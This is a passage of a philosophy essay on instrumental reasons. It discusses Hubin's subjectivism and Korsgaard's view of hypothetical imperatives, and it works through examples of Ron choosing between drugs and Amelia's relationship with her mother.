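The word "reason" therefore has a weaker meaning here. When Hubin says that Amelia has a reason to stand up to her mother, he means only that doing so best promotes her ends, and he isn't necessarily recommending it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

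Other philosophers have tried to avoid Korsgaard's conclusion by giving up the general principle. *Against All Reason* warns that once we accept one norm that holds whatever people desire, there seems to be no principled way to keep out others. It argues that no version of the principle, including Korsgaard's, is one that people could violate and could also reasonably be expected to follow. It proposes that each requirement to pursue a means comes from a particular desire. *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives* argues that "why should I care about performing the means to my ends?" isn't a serious worry.

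That seems right about most people who have an end. Someone who badly wants to get well rarely asks why he should care about the drug that will cure him. But that people do care doesn't mean they are required to, and Korsgaard was asking about the requirement. Her argument is therefore a problem for subjectivists who want "should" to bind people, but it doesn't show that Hubin's reports are false.

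### Correcting Ron and Amelia

Suppose a doctor tells Ron that he is wrong to want drug B. If means-end advice is only a report, she is telling him that B probably won't cure him, that A probably will, and that he wants a cure. An error theorist can accept all of this. If Ron understands it and still takes B, though nothing else he cares about counts in favour of B, the error theorist can say that he has chosen badly for someone who wants to get well, but not that he has broken a rule of reason.

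Korsgaard can say that, as long as Ron wills his recovery and has reason to. On her view, correcting him means holding him to a standard that applies to everyone who acts. An error theorist who rejects all such standards would have to say that the doctor's information changed Ron's preference without correcting it. If the standard does exist, it applies to more than his choice of drug, because we can also ask whether he has reason to will his recovery.

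Ends can also be corrected if means-end advice is only a report. Suppose Amelia learns that a healthy relationship with her mother would take so much effort that she would have to give up everything else she wants. As long as she wants the relationship for its own sake, she keeps working at it, even though she knows it is hopeless. Hubin says that she then has a reason to get rid of that desire if she can, because she would get more of what she wants without it. He doesn't claim that the relationship is worthless.
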